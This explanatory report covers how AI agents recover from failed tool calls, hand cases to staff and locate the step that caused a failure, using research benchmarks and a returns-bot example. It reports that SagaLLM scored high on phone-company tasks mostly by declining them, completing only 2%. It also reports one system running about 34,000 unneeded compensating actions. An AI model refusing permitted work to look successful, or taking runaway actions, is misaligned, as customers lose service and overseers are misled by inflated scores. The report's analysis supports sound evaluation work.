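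*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles recovery outside the agent and logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job. If neither works, it reverses the completed actions, starting with the latest, and reports to the agent what it has done. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or let a language model work it out.

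RAC was tested on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with tool failures added. An agent succeeded if it completed the task or declined it without leaving unwanted effects.

| Service | Ordinary agent succeeded | SagaLLM succeeded | RAC succeeded | RAC completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Shop | 90% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| Phone company | 45% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

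Almost all of SagaLLM's successes on the phone-company tasks were requests it declined, and it completed only 2% of the tasks. The success rates therefore measure how often an agent left the system in a clean state, not how often the customer got what she asked for.

In a harder test, the agent had to book separate flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even with instructions and examples for recovery. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed in all three runs.

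Three runs are too few to show that a stronger model makes recovery worse. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because Perera's team couldn't run its published code and had to modify it. RAC's results aren't fully consistent either, since one table shows three successes out of three on a planning task and another shows one out of three with the same model.

Recovery can also trigger too many actions. In a scheduling task with a permanent machine failure and no limit on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. A company should therefore cap compensating actions as well as refunds.

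If RAC can't find a way to reverse a tool's action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends email. It also needs a sign of failure, either an error message or a problem that a model detects using the developer's instructions. The refund on order 4818 went through normally, so recovery might not start. These tests show that agents can sometimes clean up after a failed tool call, but they don't measure recovery from a misread photo.

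### Matching the response to the failure

A retry may be the right response to a dropped connection, but it's useless if the bot has the wrong order number. SHIELDA, the system that Zhou and colleagues built around their 36 types of failure, therefore chooses a response in three parts: what to do immediately, whether to continue, skip the step or stop, and how to repair the state. They list 48 combinations, including these:

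| Failure | Immediate response | What the agent does next | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | Ask the user to clarify | Stops | None |
| Failed tool call | Retry after increasing delays | Continues | None |
| Poisoned memory | Reset the memory | Stops | Restore the agent's earlier state |
| Click on the wrong element | Hand over to a person | Skips the step | Compensate for outside effects |
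| Error propagation | Abandon the chain of tasks | Stops | Restore the agent's earlier state |

The method in the last row isn't enough in the kettle case. Restoring the agent's earlier state would remove 4818 from its memory but leave the refund with the stranger, so the company would also need to compensate. Retrying a failed tool call is risky for payments unless the payment program recognises the repeated request.

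Zhou and colleagues demonstrated SHIELDA on one case, in which a programming agent tried to change a protected file on the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub rejected the change, and retrying couldn't help. SHIELDA traced the file's name back through the log to the agent's original plan, added an instruction not to touch such files, and had the agent plan again, which worked. But the researchers had written the request to provoke this kind of failure, and they did the log analysis by hand. The case also doesn't test compensation, because the rejected change left nothing on GitHub to undo.

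### A handoff that a person can use

Some repairs need a person's judgment, such as whether to ask the stranger for the money back. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent goes wrong. When they can intervene, they need enough information to do it well.

For the kettle, a sound handoff would contain:

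- **The original evidence:** the customer's photos, the call recording and her own words, as well as the bot's summary.
- **The actions taken:** every tool call and its result, including the $40 refund on order 4818, the note on the stranger's account, and anything still pending.
- **What is uncertain:** the last digit of the order number could be a 3 or an 8, and nobody has checked it against the customer's orders.

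The employee should look at the photo before reading the bot's conclusion, for the same reason a reviewer agent should. The bot also has to stop working on the case, or it may issue another refund while the employee is correcting the first. The employee needs permission to change both accounts. California's rule gets a customer to a person, but it doesn't require any of this.

A company also has to plan for the number of cases handed to staff. If it hands over 4% of 10,000 weekly returns and each takes six minutes, that is 40 hours of work, or about one full-time job. If a circuit breaker stops all automated refunds for a week, staff would have to handle all 10,000 returns, which would take 1,000 hours. Without spare staff or a simpler backup procedure, the breaker would prevent wrong refunds but leave customers waiting in a long queue.

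### Replaying the run and following the value

Repairing one case doesn't prevent others like it, so the company also has to find the seed error in a log that may contain dozens of steps and several mistakes.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a decisive error as a step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and the rest of the run went correctly. The critical error is the earliest decisive error, which may not be the first mistake in the log. In 50 failed runs from existing tests, people found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the non-critical errors. Another 31.4% lasted until the end, and 6.6% went unrepaired but did no harm.

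The most direct way to test whether a suspected step caused a failure is to correct it and run the rest again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming an agent's history requires such a test. The company would run it on a copy of its systems to avoid sending real refunds, and should also rerun the original without the correction. If 17 of 20 corrected runs succeed but only three of 20 uncorrected runs do, the step probably caused the failure. If 15 of the uncorrected runs also succeed, the original failure may have been mostly bad luck.

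Replaying all 30 steps, with twenty corrected runs for each, would take 600 runs. Tracing a value back to its origin can narrow the search. The refund and the look-up both used 4818, which first appeared in the image reader's output, so an employee only has to compare that output with the photo. Tracing is harder once an agent has changed the value into something else, so each record should include the source of its values.

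### Asking a model to find the error

A language model can read a log much faster than a person, but it may misidentify the cause of a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured this accuracy on Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best result was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and only 14.2% for naming the responsible step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

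Newer models do better, especially on short logs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to name the exact step, and compared them with their own method, TrajDebug. TrajDebug looks for contradictions in the log, checks whether the agent later corrected each error, and has a model choose among the errors that could have affected the outcome.

| Failed runs | Average length | Seven models, asked directly | TrajDebug |
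|---|---|---|---|
| 126 from Who&When, automatically generated | 9 steps | 28.6–46.8% | 48.4% |
| 400 from τ²-bench customer service | 29 steps | 41.5–52.5% | 52.8% |
| 58 from Who&When, hand-crafted | 52 steps | 12.1–27.6% | 22.4% |
| 86 from programming tasks | 120 steps | 7.0–17.4% | 24.4% |

On the customer-service runs, TrajDebug found the right step in just one more run than Gemini 3.1 Pro did when asked directly. Its advantage was clearer on long programming runs. With about 50% accuracy, either method could suggest where an employee should look first, but its answer alone wouldn't justify changing the bot.

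Three annotators labelled each customer-service run and agreed almost perfectly, so disagreement about the answer doesn't explain the difficulty. They agreed less on the programming runs, so some of the models' low scores there may reflect unclear cases.

TrajDebug would probably miss the misread label, because it accepts an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and the text that the statement contradicts. The number appears as 4818 throughout the log, and the evidence against it is in a photo.

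*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor, does include images and video. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers introduced one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused the failure. Models are already very good at attributing failures in single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out of its tests because attribution there was "nearly saturated". That is encouraging for a simple returns bot, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and an otherwise successful run may contain fewer competing mistakes.

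Some failures can be traced to more than one step. The image reader misread the label, the look-up searched other customers' orders, and the reviewer didn't open the photo. Correcting any one of these could have prevented the refund. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by including 289 cases that experts labelled from several perspectives. The seed error is still worth finding, but fixing the look-up may be the easiest way to prevent the next failure.

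### Finding patterns across many failures

A company with thousands of logs can also look for places where its agents repeatedly fail. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that operate apps and websites. It grouped screens by what the user could do there, so two purchase pages counted as one state even if they looked different. It then combined many runs into a map of these states and calculated how often agents chose correctly at each state and on each move between states.

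Across eight agents and six apps or websites, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1% to 76.2%. This is partly because some states get more visits. In three of the apps and websites, the most visited quarter of the states received 52% of the visits, so those states would have had many failures even if every screen were equally difficult. A company looking for badly designed screens therefore needs each screen's failure rate as well as its number of failures.

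Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents extra guidance at the weak points, which raised the share of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points. Giving guidance everywhere lowered it by 3.2 points. On runs they hadn't used to find the weak points, the gain was 1.88 points. Of 36 combinations of agent and task, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and three got worse. The gains are small, and the tests covered only apps and websites already on the map.

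Failures with the same symptom may need different repairs. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give the example of a tool call, which can fail because the agent invented a value, the outside service is down, or the service returned a malformed answer that the agent didn't check. Their classification has 65 types of failure and records who or what was responsible, the stage at which the failure arose and the ability involved.

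One analysis covered 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from public software projects on GitHub. About 65% of the fully labelled GitHub failures arose while an agent was carrying out actions, compared with 14% of those in the papers. Faults in outside services and tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures. Misinterpreted images and other input made up only 1.0%, compared with 8.6% in the papers.

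Misread images may be more common in practice than that 1.0% suggests. A broken connection produces an error message that a developer can report, whereas a misread label may produce a refund that looks ordinary. Li and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what people notice and report. The GitHub records also end in mid-2025, before many current agents existed.

Once the company knows that its image reader confuses 3 and 8 under glare, it can search for other customers affected by the same error. It can reread the stored photos for every refund since it installed that reader and compare each order number with the claimant's own orders. This may turn up people who never reported an unexpected refund and customers who gave up waiting for theirs.
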